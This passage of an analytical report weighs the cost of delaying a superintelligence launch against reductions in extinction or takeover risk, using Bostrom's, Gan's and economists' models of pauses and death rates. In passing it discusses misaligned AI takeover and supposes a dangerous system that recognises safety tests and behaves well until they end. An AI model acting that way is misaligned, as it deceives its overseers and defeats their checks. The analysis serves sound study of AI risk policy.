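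Differences of this size can change the recommendation. Suppose that a year's delay lowers extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points and that the stakes ratio, R, is 100. If d is 0.75%, the break-even credence is 0.5%. If d is 0.37%, the delay prevents more deaths among people alive now than it causes, so both moral views favour waiting. Using Bostrom's constant hazard without any of these adjustments gives a d of 2.5% and raises the break-even credence to 4%.

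### Counting deaths or counting years of life

All these figures give every death equal weight, although about half of the people who die in a year are over 70. At current death rates, people who die in a given year lose about 20 years of life on average, while the average person alive has 45 years left. So a year's deaths remove 0.75% of the population but only about 0.33% of its remaining years of life. If AI medicine only gave people the normal remaining lifespan for their age, measuring the loss in years instead of deaths would cut d by more than half.

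A cure for ageing would largely remove this difference. An 80-year-old restored to youth, with the 1,400-year life expectancy Bostrom uses, would gain about as many years as a five-year-old. Either would lose more than a thousand years by dying just before the cure, so counting deaths and counting years would give almost the same d.

The prospect of living for centuries increases the loss and the gain from delay in the same proportion, because an AI catastrophe would take those centuries from everyone it killed. Suppose that a delay causes 0.75% of people to die but lowers extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a successful launch gives each person 100 more years, people lose an average of 0.75 years each from the delay and gain 0.5. If it gives them 1,000 more years, they lose 7.5 and gain 5, so both figures are ten times larger and their ratio is the same.

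Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far longer. On this view, deaths after 70 would count for little, which would roughly halve d. Bostrom rejects it, arguing that long life looks unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives even when they are ill, but much weaker evidence about the value of an eight-hundredth year.

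Neither measure includes illness among people who survive the delay. GeoRank reports a healthy life expectancy of 62.1 years, against a total of 73.8, so the average person spends about 12 years in less than full health. Someone with severe arthritis who lives through a year's delay has another year of pain. That year is a small loss compared with 1,400 healthy years afterwards, but a substantial one if AI medicine adds only eight years to a typical life.

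## Estimating how much extinction risk a delay removes

Mortality statistics narrow the delay cost, d, to within a factor of a few, but nobody has comparable data on the risk reduction, Δ. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Estimates of the risk reduction from a year of delay range from a small fraction of a percentage point to more than 50 points.

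### The level of risk and the change in risk

People who argue about AI usually quote the probability that a launch ends in catastrophe. Δ is that probability for a launch now minus the probability for a launch in a year. Suppose one researcher thinks a launch has an 80% chance of killing everyone and that no amount of work will change this. Another puts the risk at 5% but expects a year of testing to bring it down to 2%. Δ is zero for the first researcher and 3 percentage points for the second, so the second has the better reason to wait a year. The first may have an excellent reason never to launch, but that is a separate decision from whether to wait a year.

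The level of risk still limits Δ, because a 2% risk cannot fall by more than 2 percentage points. But a high risk justifies waiting another year only if that year would remove enough of it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant efforts to restrain AI capabilities, yet argues that the downsides of the available options can outweigh their benefits even while misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) still poses significant risk.

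### Three ways the risk might fall

Claims about delay often give a proportional reduction in risk over several years, such as "five years would halve the risk". Converting this to a yearly Δ requires a starting level of risk and an assumption about how the risk falls over that period.

The simplest assumption is that each year of delay lowers extinction risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A 20% risk that halves over five years falls by 2 points a year, and a 2% risk that halves over the same period falls by 0.2 points a year. This assumption is fine for short delays but absurd for long ones, since it implies that both risks reach zero after ten years.

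In Bostrom's basic model, the risk falls at a rate proportional to its current size. If the risk today is p₀, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r is the rate of safety progress. If the risk halves over five years, r is (ln 2)/5, or 0.139, and the risk falls by about 13% a year. A 20% risk then drops by 2.6 percentage points in the first year but only 1.5 in the fifth, because less risk remains. Bostrom states progress as a yearly percentage fall, g, and converts it with r = −ln(1 − g). The values of g and r are close when progress is slow, but a 90% yearly fall corresponds to an r of 2.3.

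Bostrom's more detailed model lets the rate of progress change over time. Before a fully capable system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, so progress is moderate. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress. After the easiest problems are solved, he expects progress to return to roughly its earlier rate for several years and then become very slow.

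The table applies all three assumptions to a 20% risk that falls to 10% over the five years after the system first exists. Under the phased assumption, the risk falls by a quarter in the first three months, by a fifth over the following year, and by about 5% a year after that. These rates are illustrative.

| Year of delay | Fixed points | Proportional decline | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
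| 2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 |

With d at 0.75%, every year of delay in the first two columns reduces extinction risk by more than the share of lives lost during it, so both moral views favour delaying that year. In the phases column, only the first two years meet that condition, so the average of 2 points a year is a poor guide to whether the third year is worthwhile.

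If the risk starts at 2%, every figure in the table is a tenth as large, and the two views disagree about whether to delay in every case. With a stakes ratio, R, of 100, the fixed reduction of 0.2 percentage points gives a break-even credence of about 2.8%. Under the phases, the break-even credence is about 0.03% for the first year and 14% for the fifth. All of these figures are consistent with a five-year delay halving the risk.

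The phased pattern seems the most realistic of the three, because researchers can learn things from a finished system that they can't learn from theory or weaker models. But its rates are guesses, and the length of the rapid phase matters a lot.

### Published estimates of what a delay achieves

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives one of the few explicit comparisons of delay and risk. It considers the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As an example, it supposes that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. If independent assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the risk might fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. The paper estimates that China would need about a year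 to catch up if American development halted, so the 35-percentage-point fall corresponds to roughly a year of delay.

That is nearly 50 times a d of 0.75%. But the group is highly uncertain about the inputs, and its example involves more than extra time. A cap on risk would also encourage companies to withdraw misaligned models and to choose safer but more expensive designs. The proportional fall in risk is 47%, which would be 9.3 percentage points from a starting risk of 20% and 0.93 points from one of 2%. Anyone who accepted that proportion would favour the delay on both moral views unless the starting risk were below about 1.6%, where the fall would be less than 0.75 points.

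In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, which allows about ten years for safety work, and 75% under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a delay of similar length, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Dividing the 68-point gap between Greenblatt's estimates by ten years gives 6.8 percentage points a year, but this overstates the effect of time alone, because Plan A also involves far more cooperation and institutional support than Plan E.

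In online debates about pausing AI, some participants expect a well-timed slowdown of five years or less to cut the risk by a factor of two or more, because it would greatly increase the total amount of safety work. Others doubt that even a long, well-timed delay would make more than a tiny difference. Suppose the risk starts at 20%, and a five-year delay halves it under the optimistic assumption but removes only a hundredth of it under the sceptical one. The average reduction is then 2 percentage points a year in the first case and 0.04 in the second. With R at 100, both moral views favour delay under the optimistic assumption, while the break-even credence is about 18% under the sceptical one, so two people with identical ethics could easily disagree about whether to delay.

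Part of this disagreement is about whether different safety methods fail together. If ten methods each catch half of all dangerous faults, and their failures are independent, about one fault in a thousand gets past all of them. If they all miss the same faults, half get through, and the other nine methods add nothing to the first. Extra years of research therefore help much more if the failures are independent.

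### A model of unilateral and mutual pauses

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The model covers the same 18-month period as the AI Futures Project's example.

1. Each country has a stock of computing power that doubles every six months, even during a pause. The leader divides its stock among customers, capability research and safety research.
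2. Danger comes from two sources. Running a model of a given capability adds risk every month, while training a stronger one adds risk with each gain in capability.
3. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies both kinds of risk by e^(−S). A year of research at the normal level adds about 1.03 to S and so cuts all later monthly risk by nearly two-thirds.
4. In a pause, capability research stops and the leader moves the freed computing power into safety research.

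If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start, it falls to 29%, and if both pause, to 27%. The two pauses have similar effects because the follower gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries, so it slows down when the leader stops. After 12 months, though, the follower would overtake a leader that remained paused, so a longer pause has to be mutual if the leader wants to stay ahead.

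| Length of mutual pause | Probability of catastrophe | Points removed by the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | |
| 1 year | 27% | 53 |
| 2 years | 6.7% | 20 |
| 3 years | 2.3% | 4.4 |
| 4 years | 1.5% | 0.8 |

If d is 0.75%, the first year of delay lowers extinction risk by about 70 times d in percentage points, while the fourth lowers it by barely more than d. Most of this decline occurs because each year's progress removes a proportion of the remaining risk, and little risk remains after the third year.

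These results are not independent evidence that pausing works. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a simplified 12-month pause lowers a single developer's risk from 75% to 40%, the figures in the AI Futures Project's example. The model extends that judgement to longer pauses and rival countries, but the judgement itself could be far too optimistic. Progress might also be slower than Gan assumes. When Gan doubles the 18 months to 36, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 26% risk instead of 6.7%.

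The results depend even more on when the danger is assumed to end. In the main version, it ends in both countries as soon as one of them completes its development, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone else. In an alternative version, the follower remains dangerous until it finishes as well. A race then ends in catastrophe 99% of the time. A two-year mutual pause lowers this to 79%, and a one-year unilateral pause lowers it only to 94%, a reduction of 5 points compared with 51 in the main version. Sharing safety research could recover much of this difference. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the unilateral pause cuts the risk from 94% to 47%.

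A mutual pause also gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts. Because computing power keeps growing, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats after two years needs only 5.7 months. The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, after month 18.9 the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating, so the pause would end before completing the second year in the table. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and a verified commitment by both countries to the same safety research extends it to month 25.5. These dates depend on invented values for what each government wants, so they are useful mainly for comparing policies.

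### When delay removes no risk or adds some

A delay removes no risk if researchers learn nothing useful from it, and under some conditions it increases the risk. Gan's single-developer model includes a case in which safety research achieves nothing. Slowing down then does not change the danger of training stronger models, but the developer spends more months running models that are already dangerous. Restricting capability research so that development takes 30 months instead of 18 raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

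The effect of a complete pause depends on when it begins. Even if safety research is useless, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk by 4.7 points. This is because the early model is not very dangerous to hold, and the computing power that accumulates during the pause later lets the developer move faster through the most dangerous stages. If the pause begins after month 12.8, the danger of holding a more capable model outweighs this gain.

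The early benefit disappears if rapid jumps in capability are riskier than gradual ones, as many researchers fear. In that case, unused computing power makes the restart more dangerous. The AI Futures Project warns that this unused computing power could cause very fast progress after an international agreement breaks down.

Gan's result for late pauses differs from Bostrom's view that a pause is most valuable once a capable system exists, because Bostrom assumes that researchers learn most at that point, while Gan's result assumes that they learn nothing. In another version of Gan's model, research becomes more productive as AI improves, and early discoveries partly lose their value. The best 12-month pause then begins at month 9.2 and cuts the risk by 47.9 points. A late pause makes sense if developers can hold the system safely and learn a lot from it.

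The remaining risk also depends on how developers use the computing power that a pause frees. In Gan's two-country model, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 29% risk if that computing power goes to safety research, but 71% if it all goes to customers. Some domestic rules increase global risk while the other country races. A cap on the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97%. The cap slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up, so two very capable and poorly secured systems are running instead of one.

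Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or even a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or to covert programmes. An exemption for national security could shift work into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent safety research. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when a pause would help more. Bostrom thinks a leading developer that uses its lead to take precautions runs fewer of these risks, because such a delay needs no enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up.

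The estimate of Δ should include the possibility that a delay raises extinction risk, weighted by its probability. Suppose that a year's pause lowers the risk by 2.6 percentage points if it works, but raises it by 5 points if development moves to a careless rival. If the chance of that shift is 20%, Δ is 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.2 × 5, or about 1.1 points. Δ falls to zero when the chance is about 34%.

A temporary pause might also become permanent. Bostrom notes that the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to gain much from an early launch, so each group finds a reason to wait. This could happen without any extinction, so it affects the loss from delay rather than Δ. If a launch has a 90% chance of success and a one-year pause has a 2% chance of becoming permanent, that risk lowers the chance that people alive now will see a successful launch by about 1.8 percentage points, more than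 twice the reduction from an ordinary year of deaths. A credible end date could therefore help them more than a slightly shorter pause.

Background risk, h, also reduces Δ. It is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If a successful launch would end this risk, waiting a year exposes everyone to it for that year. Δ is then (p₀ − p₁) − h(1 − p₁), where p₁ is the AI risk after the wait. For a 2% AI risk that halves over five years, proportional decline removes 0.26 percentage points in the first year. An h of 0.1% reduces Δ to 0.16 points, and an h of 0.3% makes it slightly negative. For a 20% AI risk, the same background risks have little effect on Δ in the first year, though they eventually limit how long even someone certain of the total view should wait.

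### Takeovers that leave people alive

Several of the figures above are for AI takeover or loss of control rather than extinction. The AI Futures Project mentions possible definitions of takeover ranging from a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre to the deaths of more than a billion people. Bostrom considers it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. He suggests treating the risk to existing people as the expected share of the population that dies.

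That share is the right adjustment only if people who survive a takeover still get the benefits of advanced medicine. If success would have brought Bostrom's 1,400 years of life, a survivor who lives only a normal lifespan loses about 97% of those years. If success would have extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the same survivor loses a third of the 60.

The total view needs a separate adjustment, because even a takeover that kills nobody could destroy most of the future's value. Suppose a year's delay lowers takeover risk by T percentage points. In a takeover, people alive now lose a share a of the benefit they would get from success, and the future loses a share b of its value. The risk reduction is worth aT to existing people and bTR to later ones, so the break-even credence is (d − aT)/(bTR). The table uses a T of 1 point, a d of 0.75% and an R of 100.

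| Result of a takeover | a | b | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 1 | 1 | both favour delay |
| Everyone lives a normal lifespan, the future loses all its value | 0.97 | 1 | both favour delay |
| Half die, the rest get advanced medicine, the future loses all its value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25% |
| Everyone gets advanced medicine, the future loses all its value | 0 | 1 | 0.75% |
| Everyone gets advanced medicine, the future loses half its value | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5% |

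The adjustment matters most when T is close to d. If a year's delay lowered takeover risk by 35 percentage points, as in the AI Futures Project's example, existing people would gain from waiting even if a takeover deprived them of only 3% of the benefits of success.

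## What people alive now should want, taken alone

Comparing the risk reduction, Δ, with the delay cost, d, shows whether one more year of waiting helps people alive now. The best total wait also depends on how Δ and d change as the wait goes on. Bostrom works this out in a series of models that starts with a crude choice and adds complications. His results depend heavily on how fast people die during the wait, and with realistic death rates, people alive now should often wait much longer than his basic model implies.

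### Launching now or never

The first model allows only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. The average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average. That is more than 40 as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold also depends on the quality of life before and after the launch. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, launching is better when the risk is below 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀). The table applies this formula to Bostrom's main case and to a weaker case where AI medicine adds only 20 years.

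| Remaining years after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33% | 67% | 93% |

The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch, so it is not the level of risk that people should accept today. Suppose the risk is 90% now but would fall to 10% in 20 years. Launching now would give people an average of 140 more years of life, compared with about 780 if they waited, even if two-fifths of them died before the launch.

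### The best launch date

Bostrom's second model lets the decision-maker choose the date.

1. Until the launch, everyone faces a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40. After a success, the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400.
2. The risk of a launch after t years is p = p₀e^(−rt), as before.
3. Average remaining life is then E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p)/m₁. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the time they live afterwards, multiplied by their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch.
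4. Differentiating E(t) shows that a slightly longer wait is worthwhile as long as rp is greater than m₀(1 − p) − m₁.
5. The two sides are equal when p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The risk reaches that level at t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best date is today.

The condition in step 4 is nearly the same as comparing Δ with d. The left side, rp, is how fast the risk is falling. On the right, m₀(1 − p) is the rate at which people who would have survived a launch die before it. The small term m₁ is subtracted because people are alive during the wait, and a year of ordinary life is worth 1/1,400 of the prize.

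Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. At first, each year of waiting lowers the risk by 2.1 percentage points but causes a loss equivalent to 1.9 points, so waiting is barely worthwhile. The best wait is 0.7 years, and the risk at launch is still 18.6%. The next table gives the best wait in years for other cases.

| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
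| 5% | now | now | now | now | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | now | now | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | now | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

In most rows, the best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. If safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, people die during the delay for almost no reduction in risk. At very high starting risks, though, even slow progress is worth decades of waiting. If there is no progress and the risk is above 97%, the best choice is never to launch.

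### Realistic death rates

These results assume that 2.5% of people die each year, about three times the real rate. Lowering this death rate, m₀, to 0.76% and keeping everything else the same raises the best wait in the 20% example from 0.7 years to 11 years. The loss from the first year of waiting falls from 1.9 percentage points to 0.5, while the benefit stays at 2.1.

A constant annual death rate of 0.76% is too low for a long wait, because people alive today get older. The next table, calculated for this report rather than taken from Bostrom, assumes that the death rate among people alive now starts at 0.74% and grows by 3% a year. This closely matches the life-table estimates of 8% dead after ten years and 30% after thirty. The rule in step 4 still applies, with the rising death rate in place of m₀.

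| Risk today | Falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | now | now | now | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | now | 7.0 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 9.2 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 28 | 25 | 19 | 13 | 6.1 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 36 | 27 | 21 | 14 | 6.3 | 2.5 |

The person-affecting view therefore favours delay over a much wider range of risks than Bostrom's table suggests. If the risk falls by 10% a year, waiting helps people alive now whenever today's risk is above about 6%, compared with 19% using Bostrom's death rate. If the risk halves every year, the threshold is 1%, compared with 3.4% using his rate.

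In the 20% example, launching now gives people an 80% chance of reaching the new era. Waiting nine years raises that to 85.5%, even though 7% of them die during the wait. Most of the gain comes in the first five years, which bring the chance to 84.7%. After about 20 years, the chance is back to 80%. So people alive now lose little if the launch comes a few years too early or too late, but they lose a good deal if it comes immediately.

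Long waits can also be best under Bostrom's own death rate if medicine achieves less. If success extends the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the best wait in the 20% example is 11 years, because a launch risks the 40 years people already have to gain only 20 more.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds preferences that people may have about their own futures. He considers pure time preference, caring less about a year of life just because it comes later. He also lets life after a success be better than life now. He models risk aversion by making each extra unit of life worth less than the one before. In his medium case, doubling the amount of life makes it only 1.67 times as valuable.

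Here is how each change affects the best wait when a 20% risk falls by 10% a year. Both columns assume a constant death rate for simplicity.

| Assumptions | Best wait at 2.5% deaths a year | Best wait at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| No time preference, same quality of life | 0.7 years | 11 years |
| Time preference of 1.5% a year | 1.7 | 12 |
| Time preference of 3% | 2.6 | 14 |
| Time preference of 5% | 3.8 | 15 |
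| Life twice as good, no time preference | 0.5 | 11 |
| Life twice as good, time preference of 3% | now | 2.4 |
| The same, with medium risk aversion | 1.1 | 4.8 |

On its own, time preference lengthens the wait, because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a success would add. When life after a success is much better, time preference shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life to begin soon. In this example with Bostrom's death rate, a gain in quality of life of about 23% is enough to reverse the effect.

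The better life would be after a success, the less time people should want to wait, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, they would still want the best chance of reaching it. Even then, with a time preference of 3%, a 2.5% death rate and risk falling by 10% a year, they should launch at once only if the risk is below 34%.

The second column shows that low death rates don't always justify a long wait. A 3% time preference combined with a doubling of quality cuts the wait from 11 years to 2.4. With a 3% time preference, a year of life 50 years from now counts for about 22% of a year today. Some people may value their own future this way, but it is a strong assumption, and much of the case for speed at realistic death rates depends on it.

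### Uneven progress and safety tests

If safety research advances quickly at first and then slows, the death rate can matter much less. In the earlier phased example, progress slows to 5% a year after 1.25 years. With a 20% starting risk, the best pause is 1.25 years at Bostrom's death rate and 1.4 years when deaths rise with age, so both pauses end when progress slows or soon after.

The difference returns when the starting risk is higher. At a starting risk of 50%, the best pause is still 1.25 years with Bostrom's death rate, but with realistic death rates it lasts as long as the 5% progress continues, up to about 13 years.

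Bostrom also lets the decision-maker change how soon a capable system exists. In many of his scenarios, people alive now do best if developers build it faster than they otherwise would, then pause before deploying it. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where the system would normally take five years to build, the best launch comes 1.3 years from the start. This advice depends on developers being able to pause once the system exists. If competition prevents that, they will have hurried without getting the pause, which is the safest part of the plan.

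His last model adds tests. The decision-maker gives equal probability to starting risks of 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, which average 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with risk p fails the test with probability p. Ignoring the effect of the safety work itself, one pass lowers the estimated risk from 50% to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%.

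With tests like these, launching early after repeated passes and continuing to work after failures is better than fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom finds that testing always raises expected value, though it can shorten or lengthen the average wait. He assumes that a dangerous system cannot recognise a test and behave well until it is over. If it can, a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

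### The old and the young

The best launch date depends on a person's age, so the interests of different generations conflict. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that death rates at each age follow the life table. Among people who care only about living longer, a 30-year-old should want to wait about 17 years and a 60-year-old a little under five. An 80-year-old should want to launch now, because their yearly chance of dying is already nearly 6%.

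Bostrom points out that people who are sick, poor or miserable also have reason to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore favour a shorter delay than someone who weights everyone equally. This is plausible for the sick and the old, but for the poor it depends on whether the new medicine reaches them.

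Bostrom also considers concern for relatives. A grandmother might accept a longer wait for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want a shorter one for hers. He expects these feelings to roughly cancel out.

### Three economic models

Bostrom's results depend almost entirely on the prospect of much longer lives. Economists have studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is higher income, and in that case people should usually accept much less risk.

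In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), Jones asks how long society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% yearly chance of ending humanity. The answer depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. Jones puts these at $250,000 and $40,000 for an average American, a ratio of about six. Society should keep running the AI until that ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

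How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. At a value of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. In this case, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a value of 2, well-being has a ceiling, and the best run is only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop at once in both cases.

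Jones finds an important exception when AI also cuts death rates. People may then reasonably accept large risks even when extra income means little to them, because the loss from extinction and the gain from better medicine are both counted in years of life. Bostrom's thresholds are much higher for this reason, and they therefore depend on a medical forecast. Houlden (2024) extends this work to pauses, and in results from code corrected in 2025, some pause is best for certain parameter values.

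Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the largest immediate extinction risk that a planner who discounts the future at 3% a year should accept in return for 30% annual growth instead of 1.75%. This discounting gives very little weight to anyone living more than a century from now, though the view isn't strictly person-affecting because the calculation has no end date. The calculation leaves out life extension.

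Their answer falls from 45% to 0.28% as the curvature parameter rises from 1 to 1.5. At 1.5, ordinary growth already provides 99.7% of the well-being that the best AI future would bring, so people alive now would gain almost nothing by taking the risk.

That 0.28% also depends on an assumption about the value of life. The published thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level at which life has zero value. With a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's ratio is six, and the last column below repeats the calculation with it.

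| Curvature | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Greater curvature still makes people more cautious, but with Jones's ratio the acceptable risk falls by a factor of about seven across the table, instead of roughly 40,000. The very low published thresholds are therefore weak evidence that people alive now should reject any risky launch. Like Bostrom's 97%, they also come from comparing launching with never launching, so they don't show how long to wait.

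Spending money on safety is an alternative to waiting. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) gives no weight to future generations in its main case. It assumes that AI poses a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, that spending could remove half of this risk, and that spending a full year of national income would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best budget averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of them.

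The 15.8% figure looks too high given the paper's inputs. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per American, but at the paper's value of $10 million per life, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000 per person. The January 2025 draft seems to count a decade of lost consumption as a single year. If all ten years count, the first dollar spent saves about 40 cents' worth of present lives, so the best budget in the main case is zero.

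Spending becomes worthwhile again if the risk is higher. At 5%, the lower of the two median estimates that Jones cites from a survey of AI researchers, the first dollar saves about two dollars' worth of present lives. If a year's delay leads to the deaths of 0.75% of people, the loss by the same measure is $75,000 per person, close to a year's income. People alive now should prefer spending up to that amount to waiting a year, if the spending would make the launch equally safe.

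### Consent and what people actually want

Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. Requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, which even he thinks may be too much.

Bostrom's models estimate what would be good for people, not who has the right to decide, and he says the models alone don't support any particular policy. Even if everyone voted purely out of self-interest, a majority could reasonably refuse a launch that maximises average life expectancy. About half the people alive are under roughly 31, and in the 20% example they should want to wait roughly 17 years or more, while the date that gives the best average result is nine years away.

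Häggström also doubts that people want what the models assume. He predicts that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject even 1% and find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to override them by claiming that they misunderstand their own interests. His prediction is a guess, not a survey result, but it is reasonable because many people alive now care whether their children outlive them and whether humanity continues.

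A simple way to include such preferences is to count a death in an AI catastrophe as worse than a death from disease. If it counts twice as much, the best wait in the 20% example with realistic deaths rises from nine to 14 years. If it counts ten times as much, the best wait is 26 years. By then a quarter of the people alive today would have died, and the risk at launch would be about 1.3%. The same adjustment can represent the fear that a misaligned AI might do something worse to people than kill them.

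### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

Bostrom suggests that the risk can be read as the expected share of people who die. Critics have objected to what this implies in a case where killing 97% of humanity would give the other 3% 1,400 years each. The launch-or-never model favours the killing, which almost everyone would call monstrous, because the average of 42 years per person exceeds the 40 that people have now.

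The comparison is even stranger on the total view, because the gamble, with its 97% chance of extinction, would probably end humanity, while the massacre would leave about 250 million survivors who could rebuild. Anyone with even slight concern for future generations should therefore think the gamble is worse, everything else being equal.

Defenders of the model can reply that the two cases differ in other ways. Killing people violates their rights in a way that allowing a risky technology may not. The massacre also produces extreme inequality, while in the gamble everyone lives or dies together. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but they appeal to rights and fairness, which the model leaves out. A defender who relies on them has to admit that average life expectancy alone cannot settle the matter.

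The objection also applies at lower risks. Launching at a risk of 18.6%, as the basic model favours in the 20% example, means about 1.5 billion expected deaths. But people also die during the wait, and on a person-affecting view a death from cancer still counts even though nobody killed the person. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much worse it is to cause a death than to allow one, and the answer could change the best wait by years, as the weights of two and ten above illustrate.

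### Would the launch date keep receding?

Another worry is that a rule that counts only the interests of people alive at the time would postpone the launch forever. If the best wait today is three years, and the people alive next year face the same choice, they might also decide to wait three years, and so on.

The launch date would keep moving later only if the risk did not fall in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, the decision-maker launches once the risk has fallen to a fixed level. After the first year of a three-year wait, progress has brought the risk closer to that level and two years remain, so the launch date does not change.

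With realistic ages, the launch date does slip a little. People alive today become more likely to die as they grow older, so waiting longer eventually becomes worse for them than launching. But a presentist who redoes the calculation each year also counts the children born since, whose risk of dying is low, so the average death rate stays near 0.76%. In the 20% example, this presentist launches after about 11 years instead of nine.

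Procrastination is a serious danger. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. A government could keep postponing a launch in the same way, because the immediate danger feels larger each time than it did when the date was far off. He expects competition between developers to prevent this in most cases, but a single dominant developer or an international body could delay indefinitely.

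### Children born during the wait

If the launch could happen today, neither variant of the person-affecting view counts these children, but a presentist must count them once they are born. Counting each child only from birth accounts for the difference between nine years and 11.

Counting people born during the delay from the start would change the result far more, but it would treat creating extra happy people as a benefit, which a person-affecting view denies. Births still outnumber deaths worldwide, so each year of waiting would increase the number of people who could enjoy a successful launch, and waiting would seem to have no downside as long as the population kept growing.

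## Estimating how much future the total view puts at stake

People alive now gain from waiting only while safety research makes fairly fast progress. Any case for waiting longer depends on benefits to later generations, and therefore on the stakes ratio, R. Published estimates of how many people could still be born range from about 20 billion to at least 10⁵², so R is far more uncertain than the delay cost, d.

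### Building the ratio

R compares two totals of well-being. Each is a number of people multiplied by the length and quality of their lives:

R = (later people × years each × quality) / (people alive now × years each × quality)

The years counted for people alive now are those they would live after a successful launch. If success gives each of eight billion people another 100 years, and one further generation of the same size then lives equally long and well, R is 1. If humanity instead lasts a million years at that population, as in Greaves and Ord's example, 10,000 such generations follow and R is 10,000.

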